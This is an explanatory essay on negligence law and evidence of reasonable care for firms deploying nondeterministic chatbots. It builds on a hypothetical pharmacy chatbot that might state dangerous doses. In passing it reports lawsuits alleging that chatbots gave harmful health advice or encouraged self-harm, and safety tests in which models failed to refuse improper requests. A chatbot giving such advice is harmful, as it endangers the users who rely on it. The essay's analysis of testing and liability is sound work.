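# Evidence of reasonable care when deploying a nondeterministic AI model

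## Reasonable care and models whose outputs vary

In negligence law, reasonable care is the care that a reasonable person or firm would take in the same circumstances. A firm that injures someone by taking less care can owe that person compensation. Courts know this old standard well, but it is awkward to apply to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Most of these models are nondeterministic, meaning they can give different outputs to the same input. Nobody can list everything such a model might say, so its outputs can't all be checked in advance. A firm sued over its use of one has to defend itself with partial evidence, mostly test samples and records of how it ran and monitored the system.

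A hypothetical pharmacy chain has a chatbot on its website that holds one million conversations a month. Customers ask about opening hours, refills, side effects and, often, how much of a medicine to take. The chain rents the model from an AI company and adds its own instructions and medicine leaflets. It most wants to prevent answers that state a dangerous dose. Before testing anything, it defines a dangerous dose in writing as an amount or frequency above the maximum in the medicine's approved labelling for the person the customer has described, and it counts any answer that states one as a failure.

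The definition leaves out many other harms. For example, a chatbot might play down a symptom and keep a customer from seeing a doctor. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led the plaintiff to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. The pharmacy chain would need a separate definition and separate tests for that harm.

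### The negligence claim

Suppose a customer takes twice the safe amount of a painkiller on the chatbot's advice and ends up in hospital. In the United States, a negligence claim rests mostly on state common law, which judges build up case by case, so the wording differs between states, but the core is fairly stable. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists the elements as duty, breach, causation and injury (also called damage). The plaintiff has to prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more than 50 percent likely to be true.

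Duty is seldom hard to establish, because courts now define it broadly as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. Injury is also easy to determine here. If the chatbot states a dangerous dose and the customer ignores it, the customer has no claim, however careless the chain was.

Causation has two parts. First, the customer must show that the harm would not have happened but for the chain's conduct, and the chain may answer that no extra precaution would have stopped this particular output. Second, the harm must not be too remote or unforeseeable, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. Choi thinks a firm with a nondeterministic model has a weak defense on this second part if it argues that nobody could have predicted the exact output. The precise manner of injury does not matter so long as the firm should have foreseen its general nature, and a wrong dose from a pharmacy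 chatbot is foreseeable.

Most of the evidence concerns the remaining element, breach, which is the failure to take reasonable care. A jury ordinarily decides whether there was a breach, using an objective test of what a reasonably prudent person would have done, regardless of what the defendant knew. According to Choi, ignorance of a commonly used technique does not excuse someone who builds AI models. Matching the rest of the industry is also not enough if the whole industry lags behind acceptable precautions. But the standard does not require the use of cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice.

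Strictly, the chain does not have to prove anything. In practice, a plaintiff who shows that the chain never tested dosing questions has strong evidence of a lack of reasonable care, and the chain needs evidence to give the jury in response. Courts give some records far more weight than others, and the American rules for AI are still unsettled. Courts often follow the summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project announced in 2024, is still in draft.

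English law uses much the same elements. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce considers the common law flexible enough for courts to extend existing doctrine to such harms by analogy. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* summarises the statement as saying that a business cannot escape responsibility for false information merely because a chatbot produced it. In the European Union, each country's own law still largely governs fault-based claims. The EU withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have introduced some common rules, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for something like it.

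### Strict liability

Negligence depends on a producer's conduct, but strict liability makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product whether or not it took care. Records of tests and reviews are therefore no defence in themselves under strict liability. Giella (2026) reports in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that A5607, a bill before the New Jersey legislature, would class chatbots as consumer products, and that providers could be liable even if they had exercised all reasonable care in design and distribution. The bill went to a committee of the state Assembly in October 2026 and was still there in mid-November.

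*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the new definition of a product includes software. A recital in the directive's explanatory preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's *EU: Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*. The rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date that the Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* brought forward by one day.

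Choi points out that notions of reasonableness now govern most of American products liability, and that lawyers still dispute whether AI counts as a product when teams of people continually manage it behind the scenes. Evidence of care may therefore matter even in a case that begins as a products liability claim.

### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and passes these to a procedure that picks one. The chosen token joins the text so far, and the cycle repeats. When the procedure draws at random according to the probabilities, engineers call it sampling. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the leading candidates. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and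 $T$ the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service system has four candidates for its next move. The most likely, looking up the order, has a probability of 86.9 percent at temperature 0.5, 63.7 percent at 1 and 45.3 percent at 2. The probability of denying the customer's request rises from 0.1 percent to 1.9 and then 7.9 percent over the same temperatures. At any temperature above zero, the system could still choose the denial unless the operator excludes unlikely candidates. In a dosing answer, the unlikely candidate could be a "4" where the label allows "2", and the model would then write the rest of the sentence to fit the 4.

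In practice, a model's answers still vary at temperature zero, even though the procedure always takes the highest-scoring token and makes no random draw. This happens because computers store numbers to a limited precision and round them, so the order of additions can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> first and then adds 0.1, it returns 0.1.

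Rounding affects the scores differently from run to run because the additions do not always happen in the same order. A busy server groups requests from many users into batches, and the software splits up its long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A customer's question may be processed with dozens of others at nine on a Monday morning but alone at three in the morning, which changes the last digits of the scores. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, that change is enough to swap them, and the two texts can differ from that point on.

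The AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in September 2025 for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives the physicist's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The company then replaced the batch-sensitive calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

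The repair slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, the time to produce 1,000 short outputs rose from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the method with an average slowdown of 34.35 percent. SGLang also lets the user fix the seed, the starting number of the random draw, which makes answers repeatable even above temperature zero. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that other such programs have begun to follow.

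Batching can still change a model's answers. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran school mathematics problems through a small model, first one at a time and then in batches of 32, and 53.8 percent of the answers differed somewhere. Retraining the model reduced this to 38.1 percent but made it somewhat less accurate. In another of the paper's tests, batching did not change one model's scores on texts of 512 tokens at any batch size tried, but on texts of 384 tokens it affected about 54 percent of the steps in batches of 8 or 16. A firm that tested only at 512 tokens could honestly record perfect repeatability and then lose it in service. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the processors can also significantly change a model's answers.

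### Repeatable answers and unlisted questions

If the pharmacy chain pays for the repair and its chatbot becomes fully deterministic, the same input will always give the same output. But nobody can list all the inputs the chatbot might receive, which is a separate problem that people often confuse with nondeterminism.

Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible outputs of 20 tokens. The same arithmetic applies to a customer's message. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list. One parent gives a child's weight in pounds, another misspells the brand, and a third mentioned a second medicine four messages earlier. If a deterministic model passes a test, it will pass again on that exact input as long as nothing in the system changes, but it may still fail on the next parent's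 wording.

A little notation helps to keep the two difficulties apart. Let $w(x)$ be the share of conversations that bring input $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the answer to $x$ is a failure. The failure rate, the share of uses that produce a failure, is

$$r = \sum_x w(x)\,q(x).$$

Determinism makes every $q(x)$ either 0 or 1, but it does not reduce the number of inputs or necessarily lower $r$. Suppose two questions are equally common, and the model has a 5 percent chance of giving a dangerous answer to the first and a 60 percent chance on the second. Sampling gives a failure rate of 32.5 percent. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it never fails on the first question and always fails on the second, so the rate rises to 50 percent.

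A deterministic model can be consistently wrong. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, tested four models on requests that touched on safety and security. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, failed about 8 percent of the time at temperature zero and about 3 percent at 0.8, while the failure rates of the other three barely changed. Repeatability is still useful because it helps engineers reproduce a fault and check that a change has fixed it.

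### One passed test and a million conversations

Suppose an employee of the chain asks the chatbot for the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen and gets a correct answer. That one answer is almost no evidence of how often the chatbot fails. If one conversation in 10,000 produced a failure, a randomly chosen test conversation would pass 99.99 percent of the time, and if one in 100 did, it would still pass 99 percent of the time. With a million conversations a month, the chain could expect 100 failures a month at the first rate and 10,000 at the second. The number of uses in a period, or exposure, determines how many people a given failure rate affects, so even a rate that sounds small can affect many.

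Broadwater's experiment shows that even a few repeated runs can miss failures. Broadwater put about 90 prompts to each model three times at temperature zero, as many standard safety tests do, and then 100 times. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower after 100 runs. The models were small or are now old, and the failures were mostly harmful or incoherent replies, or lapses in refusing improper requests, so the rates do not carry over to a current pharmacy chatbot, though the lesson about repetition does.

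The same data also show why the chain should fix its definition of failure before seeing the results. For GPT-OSS-20B, the estimate was 1,262 incidents per 100,000 uses when only harmful output counted, and 7,821 when failures to refuse and gibberish counted as well. A firm that chose its definition afterward would have trouble defending that choice in court.

### What the developer can test and what the deployer can

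The AI company that built the model is its developer, and the pharmacy chain that uses it with customers is the deployer. An injured customer can sue both. Och notes in *Negligence & AI* that plaintiffs can name several defendants without first identifying which one is responsible, then use discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, to find out who controlled the risk. They may allege, among other duties, a duty to test the model for its specific use and a duty to select a tool suited to the task. Courts decide whether those duties exist.

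The developer can run the bare model millions of times, compare versions and change the numerical routines on its servers. But it does not know the chain's instructions, leaflets or customers, so its general safety scores are weak evidence about ibuprofen questions on this website. The chain can test the assembled system on the kinds of question its customers ask, and it can restrict what the chatbot may answer. However, it rents the model as a managed service that runs on the developer's machines, so it cannot see whose requests are batched with its customers' or choose the numerical routines. Hydari and Iqbal observe that a fixed seed usually cannot remove this variation in a managed service, whereas a firm that hosts a model itself may be able to control the versions, routines and batching.

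For the dosing failure, the chain is therefore responsible for most of the useful testing. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the UK Taskforce's similar view that careless users of AI and makers of narrow applications are more likely to be liable than the developers of general-purpose models. If the chain retrained the model on its pharmacists' own conversations, it would become a developer too. The original developer would then have a stronger argument that it could not have foreseen the harm. Choi thinks this argument is most plausible when a third party's retraining has substantially changed how the model behaves.

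## What courts treat as proof of care

The same document can help either side in court, depending on what it is offered to prove. Suppose the pharmacy chain runs 2,000 test conversations about doses in March and finds three failures. It adds a filter that checks each answer against the maximum dose on the label, repeats the test and finds no failures. The chatbot goes live in April, and in June a customer takes a dangerous dose on its advice.

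Both sides will want the jury to see the March report. The customer's lawyer can use it to prove that the chain foresaw this type of harm, knew its own chatbot could cause it, and had a feasible precaution. The last point is especially damaging if the chain switched the filter off in May because it slowed the answers. The chain will offer the report as proof that it took adequate care. That is harder to prove, because it depends on how low the failure rate had to be and how much testing was enough.

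### The type of harm and the exact output

Foreseeability depends on the general type of harm because firms must choose precautions before any accident happens, so they aim them at types of accident. The chain's filter works against a wrong dose of ibuprofen or aspirin, however the chatbot phrases it. Any accident is also unique if described in enough detail. If plaintiffs had to prove that the exact output was foreseeable, hardly any would win, and firms with the most erratic models would have the best defence.

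A well-known British example is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workers left a manhole open in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords ruled for the boy because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion was not. American courts take much the same approach. Choi adds that releasing a volatile system without proper controls may be the careless act.

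The parties can still argue about how broadly to describe the type. Suppose the chatbot gives the right dose of a cholesterol drug but wrongly adds that grapefruit juice is safe with it. The chain would call this a mistake about a drug interaction, which its tests never covered, and the customer would call it dangerous advice about medicines. The customer probably has the better argument, since any pharmacy knows about interactions.

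A firm's own publications can establish that a harm was foreseeable. Rebecca Crootof, writing in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, calls several harms that people have linked to ChatGPT foreseeable, including encouragement of self-harm. She notes that OpenAI described these categories of harm, and its attempts to reduce them, in March 2023. A jury would then have to decide whether those attempts were reasonable.

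### Industry custom and the tugboats without radios

Defendants often argue that they followed common industry practice. The leading American case on this defence is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In 1928, two tugs sailed into a gale and lost two coal barges they were towing. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

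If every other pharmacy chain launches its chatbot after fifty test questions, that custom is some evidence that fifty are enough, but a jury can still find that the whole industry tests too little. Custom can also help the plaintiff. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a case against a landlord who had not used shatterproof glass in a shower door, New York's highest court let a jury hear that landlords commonly did.

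Courts treat compliance with a written standard or regulation as relevant but rarely conclusive evidence of reasonable care, although breaking a safety statute can be enough to establish a breach of the duty of care. Some legislatures have given compliance more weight for particular products.

### The survey of 107 cases

In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) looked at how courts use standards in practice. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" close to "liability", read the results, and kept the 107 cases that discussed a standard in substance. Most were about physical products such as ladders, forklifts and cars. They summarised each case, outlined the article, and gave the summaries and outlines to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which looked for further patterns and drafted the survey and the part on AI.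 Hurwitz revised that draft.

The article describes this process openly, including prompts that asked ChatGPT whether it was making anything up. Some errors remain, including a footnote that combines two unrelated cases under one name, so a lawyer should look up any case before relying on it. The sample leaves out unreported decisions, and the article doesn't report how often each argument succeeded. Its main conclusion, that compliance is almost never conclusive and noncompliance is rarely enough by itself, is more reliable than its details because it matches what courts have held since *The T.J. Hooper*.

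Hurwitz and Lu draw seven recurring questions from the cases. Two are which type of claim the plaintiff brings and whether a statute gives the standard special force. The table lists the other five, each with a case and an application to the pharmacy chain.

| Question | Example from the survey | The pharmacy chain |
|---|---|---|
| What is the standard supposed to prove? | *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008): an expert could use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible | A filter that a rival adopts next year may help show that the chain could have built one this year |
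| Was it current at the time? | *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002): a 1975 standard could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974 | A July paper about dosing errors is weak proof of what the chain should have known in June |
| Does it apply to this defendant? | *Noskowiak v. Bobst* (2005): workplace rules for employers were irrelevant to a manufacturer | Guidance for model developers may not suit a firm that rents its model |
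| Who wrote it, and how? | *Fayerweather v. Menard* (2003): the record raised doubts about whether the committee represented a broad cross-section | A checklist from chatbot vendors invites the same doubt |
| Has the expert really applied it? | *Milanowicz v. Raymond* (2001): the judge excluded an expert who listed standards but never applied them | An expert must connect the standard to this chatbot's tests |

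Hurwitz and Lu predict that in AI cases, standards will first matter as evidence, mainly through expert witnesses, and that courts are unlikely to let standards define the duty of care any time soon. They expect much of the argument to be about whether the firm had a defensible safety process at all, because many plaintiffs will complain of missing safeguards or monitoring and few will be able to cite a precise engineering rule. They also expect disputes about timing, since firms keep updating their models. For example, a plaintiff will argue that a July update proves the fix was feasible in June, and the firm will answer that the court shouldn't punish it for improving the model.

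Courts have good reason to be cautious about custom in AI. An old custom is persuasive because it reflects what an industry has learned from years of accidents, and a new industry has had little time to learn. But courts may still be tempted to accept a well-known framework as good enough, because the jury would otherwise have very little to measure the firm against.

### When a firm breaks its own policy

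A young industry has few settled engineering rules, so the firm's own policy may be the most concrete standard a jury sees. Suppose the chain's policy requires a pharmacist to read 200 dosing conversations every week. If the pharmacist's signed reviews cover every week until the injury, they are useful evidence of care. If the reviews stopped before the injury, the customer's lawyer will read the policy to the jury and ask why the chain ignored a precaution it had thought necessary.

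In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), one of the cases in the survey, a company was criminally prosecuted after its truck reversed into a police officer and killed him. The truck had no working reversing alarm, although the company's safety manual required one. The charge depended on negligence, and the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the jury to treat the breach of the manual as evidence of it.

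Breaking its own policy doesn't by itself prove that a company failed to take reasonable care. The chain could argue that 200 conversations a week was more than reasonable care required, and that 50 would have been enough. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), a federal court in Michigan treated a utility's internal standards as relevant but not binding. A policy also doesn't usually create a new legal duty by itself. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts typically look for evidence that someone relied on the promise or that risk increased.

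Although these rules could lead a firm to write vague policies, or none, the chain would do better to promise only the reviews it can carry out and then keep the signed records. Without specific policies, it would lose its best evidence of care, and a jury would still judge its conduct by an outside standard.

### The split over strict liability

Evidence that helps in a negligence case may be inadmissible when the plaintiff claims that a product was defective. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a case about a scaffold, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a manufacturer can't use compliance with industry standards or government regulations to show that its design was safe under the state's risk-utility test, which weighs a product's dangers against its usefulness. The court reasoned that compliance evidence "does not prove any characteristic of the product" and draws the jury's attention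 to the manufacturer's conduct, which is irrelevant under strict liability.

Other courts are more willing to admit evidence of industry custom and standards. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), California's highest court held that a jury may hear about industry custom for limited purposes, such as whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost, but not as proof that the manufacturer took care. In *Church Insurance v. Trippe* (2005), a federal court in New York said that standards are mostly irrelevant when a single item was made incorrectly, but may help a jury decide whether a design was reasonably safe.

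The Pennsylvania reasoning might not exclude all of the chain's evidence. A certificate for good management describes the firm's conduct and would probably be inadmissible. A measured failure rate describes the chatbot, so the chain could argue that the rate is a characteristic of the product. This argument would be new to most courts, and the chain would need it only if the court had already rejected its claim that the chatbot is a service and not a product.

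### Expert testimony about test results

Jurors can't easily judge whether 2,000 test conversations were enough, so each side will hire an expert. In federal court, a judge first decides whether the jury may hear that expert. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 puts the burden on the side calling the witness, which must show that four things are more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
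- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion applies those methods reliably to the facts of the case.

The "more likely than not" wording dates from December 2023. Judges also use the factors the Supreme Court suggested in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), which include whether the method is testable, its known error rate and whether the field accepts it. In 1999, *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* extended this screening to engineers and other technical experts. State courts have their own rules, and some still rely mainly on general acceptance in the field.

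Suppose the chain's statistician wants to use the second March test to testify that fewer than one in 500 dosing conversations produced a failure. The judge may want to know where the 2,000 questions came from, because questions that employees made up may not reflect what customers ask. The customer's lawyer will ask who graded the answers and how often that grader made mistakes. If the developer replaced the model in May, the statistician will need a reason to think that the March results still applied in June.

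A weakness in expert testimony doesn't always keep it out, because judges leave many disputes to cross-examination, where they affect the weight the jury gives the evidence. In the cases that Hurwitz and Lu surveyed, an expert who failed to cite a standard often still testified, but an expert who invoked one without applying it risked exclusion. In *Jackson v. E-Z-GO* (2018), for instance, a federal court in Kentucky excluded an opinion about warnings because the expert had mentioned a safety standard without applying it or citing any literature. Judges can also exclude relevant material under a separate rule if it is too likely to mislead. An official-looking certificate may mislead jurors if they take it for the legal test.

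*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) suggests that tests could be better evidence of care for AI models than for ordinary software. A conventional program can fail anywhere along any path through its code, and nobody can run every path. A neural network is a smooth mathematical function, so its results on a well-chosen sample give some indication of how it will perform on similar inputs. But Choi concedes that models often perform worse in real use than in tests, and that measuring the quality of newly generated output is much harder than counting correct classifications. The pharmacy chatbot generates text, so testing it has less of this advantage over testing ordinary software.

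### How AI cases have gone so far

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims online, found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, that customers could claim the bereavement discount after travelling. Another page of the airline's website said they could not. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The airline gave no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the tribunal had no evidence of testing to weigh. The decision doesn't bind American courts, or even other Canadian ones, but it shows how easily a deployer can lose if it offers no evidence of care.

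In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her teenage son's suicide, alleging that the harm was foreseeable and that the company had failed to build in protections. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage and let the main claims proceed. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether the company was careless. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites a January 2026 report that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases. As a result, no trial examined the company's precautions. Hurwitz and Lu think such early settlements may slow the growth of precedent, even as they push companies to change their practices.

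*Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance system, reached a jury. Tesla wanted to cite an engineering standard that classifies levels of automated driving, to show that its system required full-time supervision by the driver. The plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude the standard as prejudicial, but the judge allowed it. In August 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

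Many newer claims remain allegations. Gibson (2026), in *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, reports three suits in San Francisco. The complaint in one, over the suicide of a 15-year-old, describes ChatGPT's safeguards as insufficient. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects that suit to give other plaintiffs a model whether or not it succeeds. Such complaints can show what plaintiffs will ask to see, but they are not evidence that a firm's tests were inadequate.

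### A professional standard for AI developers

Because there are so few findings, scholars have proposed changes to how plaintiffs prove a breach. Choi considers treating AI developers like doctors and lawyers. The jury in an ordinary negligence case can reject an industry's customs as careless, as Hand did with the tugs, but in a malpractice case it can only decide whether the defendant departed from the profession's customary practice. Expert witnesses usually have to establish what that practice is, and even a minority school of thought can count as acceptable. Under this standard, a developer whose methods matched those of a recognised group of experts would have a strong defence.

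In Choi's view, an occupation qualifies for this treatment if it meets three conditions:

- The work requires judgment because the science is uncertain.
- Some serious harm is unavoidable even when people do the work well.
- Society depends on the service despite that harm.

Choi finds that AI development leans towards meeting the first condition and meets the second, because even competent work can be expected to produce harmful outcomes. It does not yet meet the third, so *AI Malpractice* favours strict liability for now. Once society depends on AI, Choi would apply the professional standard where experts still disagree and ordinary reasonable care where they agree. The case for strict liability rests on how essential AI was in 2024, and is weaker now that more than a billion people use AI. In a shorter essay on negligence, Choi says the customary standard is arguably a better fit while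 practices are changing quickly.

Crootof, in the Jotwell review, agrees about strict liability for now but has several objections to the framework. She finds words such as "substantial" and "essential" vague, and because judges choose the standard of care, she worries that an early mistake could become lasting precedent. She also doubts that courts need a single standard for all AI work. A pharmacist who accidentally fills a prescription with the wrong drug is judged by the ordinary standard, even though pharmacy is a profession. Her most serious objection is that the professional standard could protect a company like OpenAI from liability for unintended harms because it does more than most competitors, however little they do.

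Hurwitz and Lu add that AI engineers have no licensing body to discipline them, which may make courts less willing to defer to their customs. Choi anticipates this objection and replies that courts applied the customary standard to doctors when medicine was still badly organised and had little prestige. That answers the historical point, but a patient today can at least complain to a medical board. In any case, the pharmacy chain would gain little from the proposal, which concerns people who build models, because the chain mainly decides how to deploy one.

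### Letting a malfunction serve as evidence of breach

Ramakrishnan would make breach easier to prove. A plaintiff who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without expert testimony or other evidence of carelessness. The jury could then find a breach but wouldn't have to. A stronger version would require the defendant to prove it had taken care.

The proposal extends an old doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), which allows a jury to infer negligence from an accident of a kind that ordinarily happens because someone was careless. Many states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests that an AI model might count as malfunctioning if it does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, or if it violates a clear safety expectation. A pharmacy chatbot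 that states twice the maximum dose would seem to violate such an expectation. Ramakrishnan writes mainly about developers, but a court could apply the same reasoning to the pharmacy chain.

Ramakrishnan admits that plaintiffs in the worst cases would probably find enough evidence to reach a jury anyway. The benefit would be lower costs and less uncertainty, which would also improve the settlements they could get. Expert witnesses are a particular difficulty because many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them or need those companies' cooperation.

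Choi's observation that competent work still produces harm suggests an objection. With a million conversations a month, even a careful chain will eventually have a failure, so why should one failure count as evidence of carelessness? The answer depends on how much more often careless firms fail. Suppose a share $c$ of firms are careless, each firm has the same exposure, and careless firms fail $k$ times as often as careful ones. The share of failures that come from careless firms is then

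$$\frac{ck}{ck + (1-c)}.$$

If 5 percent of firms are careless and they fail 100 times as often as careful firms, they produce 84 percent of the failures, so a jury can reasonably infer carelessness from a failure. If they fail only twice as often, they produce under 10 percent, and that inference would usually be wrong. Nobody has measured this ratio, $k$, for pharmacy chatbots. Under the weaker version of the proposal, the chain could still show the jury its test results and argue that it was one of the careful firms.

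Ramakrishnan also worries that any form of liability discourages firms from investigating and disclosing risks. The pharmacy chain's March report, for example, gave the customer proof that the chain knew about dangerous doses, and a firm that never investigates creates no such report. The objective standard of care reduces the temptation to avoid investigating, because a jury can find that a reasonable firm would have tested, but it is less effective against risks that nobody outside the company yet knows about. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts can't solve this problem by adjusting liability rules, and calls for regulation that lets government or neutral experts check whether developers are properly investigating the risks.

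## How low the failure rate has to be

Suppose the pharmacy chain has tested its chatbot well and knows that one conversation in 10,000 produces a dangerous dose. A jury can't tell from that number alone whether the chain took reasonable care, and American negligence law has no fixed figure to compare it with. The main options are to compare it with the cost of preventing more failures or with the record of people or other systems doing the same work, and these comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

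### The cost of a precaution

Learned Hand, the judge in the tugboat case, gave the best-known answer in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was away, and the court had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame for leaving it unattended. Hand weighed the burden of the precaution, $B$, against the probability of an accident, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

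$$B < P \times L.$$

Under this formula, a firm must take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. American juries seldom hear the formula because judges usually tell them only to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, but lawyers can still use its reasoning in their arguments. English law has not adopted it, but *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) describes it as a way to make explicit how English courts already balance risks.

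Suppose the chain's dose filter costs $200,000 a year and cuts the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 1 in 50,000. Over 12 million conversations a year, failures fall from 1,200 to 240, so the filter prevents 960. Most of those would have done no harm, because the customer would have read the packet or the dose was only slightly too high. If 1 in 100 would have injured someone, at an average cost of $50,000, the filter prevents 9.6 injuries and $480,000 of harm a year. A chain that left out the filter to save $200,000 would find that decision hard to defend.

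These figures are invented, and in a real case the chain would know some of them much better than others. Invoices show what the filter costs, tests can estimate the two failure rates, and hospital bills give a rough cost per injury. The share of failures that injure someone is the least certain figure. An injured customer may never connect the injury with the chatbot, and a customer who ignored the bad advice has little reason to report it. The answer depends heavily on this share:

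| Share of failures that injure someone | Injuries prevented a year | Harm prevented a year | Does the $200,000 filter cost less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96 | $4,800,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6 | $480,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 240 | 4 | $200,000 | Break-even |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.96 | $48,000 | No |

The average cost of an injury can also be too low. If the $50,000 covers only injuries that people survive, and one injury in 500 is a death valued at $10 million, including deaths raises the average by about $20,000.

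The formula applies to one precaution at a time, so it doesn't produce a single acceptable failure rate. With the filter running, 240 failures a year remain, and on the original assumptions they cause $120,000 of harm. If having a pharmacist approve every dosing answer would cost $3 million a year, reasonable care doesn't require it, even if the pharmacists never make a mistake. The acceptable rate is whatever remains after the chain has taken every precaution worth its cost, and it falls as precautions get cheaper.

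Berz objects that economic models need inputs that people can reasonably know, and that opaque AI systems often don't provide them. This is a serious problem for the doctors Berz writes about, who must decide whether to trust a diagnostic tool for a particular patient. The chain is better placed because it can count dangerous doses without understanding how the model produced them. It can also try a range of values for the share of failures that cause injury and see whether the decision changes. If its best estimate is a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the calculation doesn't settle the decision, and the chain should be wary of relying on the end that saves it money.

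### Comparison with people and other machines

A jury could instead compare the chatbot with whoever would otherwise have answered the question. *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) turns this idea into a legal test. An AI system would count as negligent if it injured people at a higher rate than the combined rate for all the humans and AI systems doing the same activity. Diamantis includes both because a comparison with people alone would set the bar too low, since AI can and should outperform them at many tasks, and there are often too few similar AI systems to compare only with each other.

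Suppose people do 90 percent of the driving in a city and have four crashes per million miles, while automated cars do the rest and have one. The combined rate is 3.7, so a company whose cars have three crashes per million miles would pass the test. If automated cars later did half the driving, the combined rate would fall to 2.5 and the same company would fail. Diamantis sees this rising standard as an advantage and argues that the test would encourage firms to release every system that makes people safer overall, and no others.

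The test would protect a company from liability even if its self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone, provided that its cars caused fewer accidents than the baseline. Diamantis confirmed this in *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, a June 2024 interview in Corporate Crime Reporter.

That makes the test too lenient about cheap precautions. If pharmacists stated a dangerous dose in one conversation in 5,000, the chatbot would pass at one in 10,000 without the filter, even though the harm the filter prevents outweighs its cost. The chain would also struggle to find a baseline. Records of dispensing errors cover wrongly filled prescriptions, not bad advice. And a customer who asks the chatbot about a dose at midnight may have no pharmacist to ask, so the realistic alternative could be a web search or a guess.

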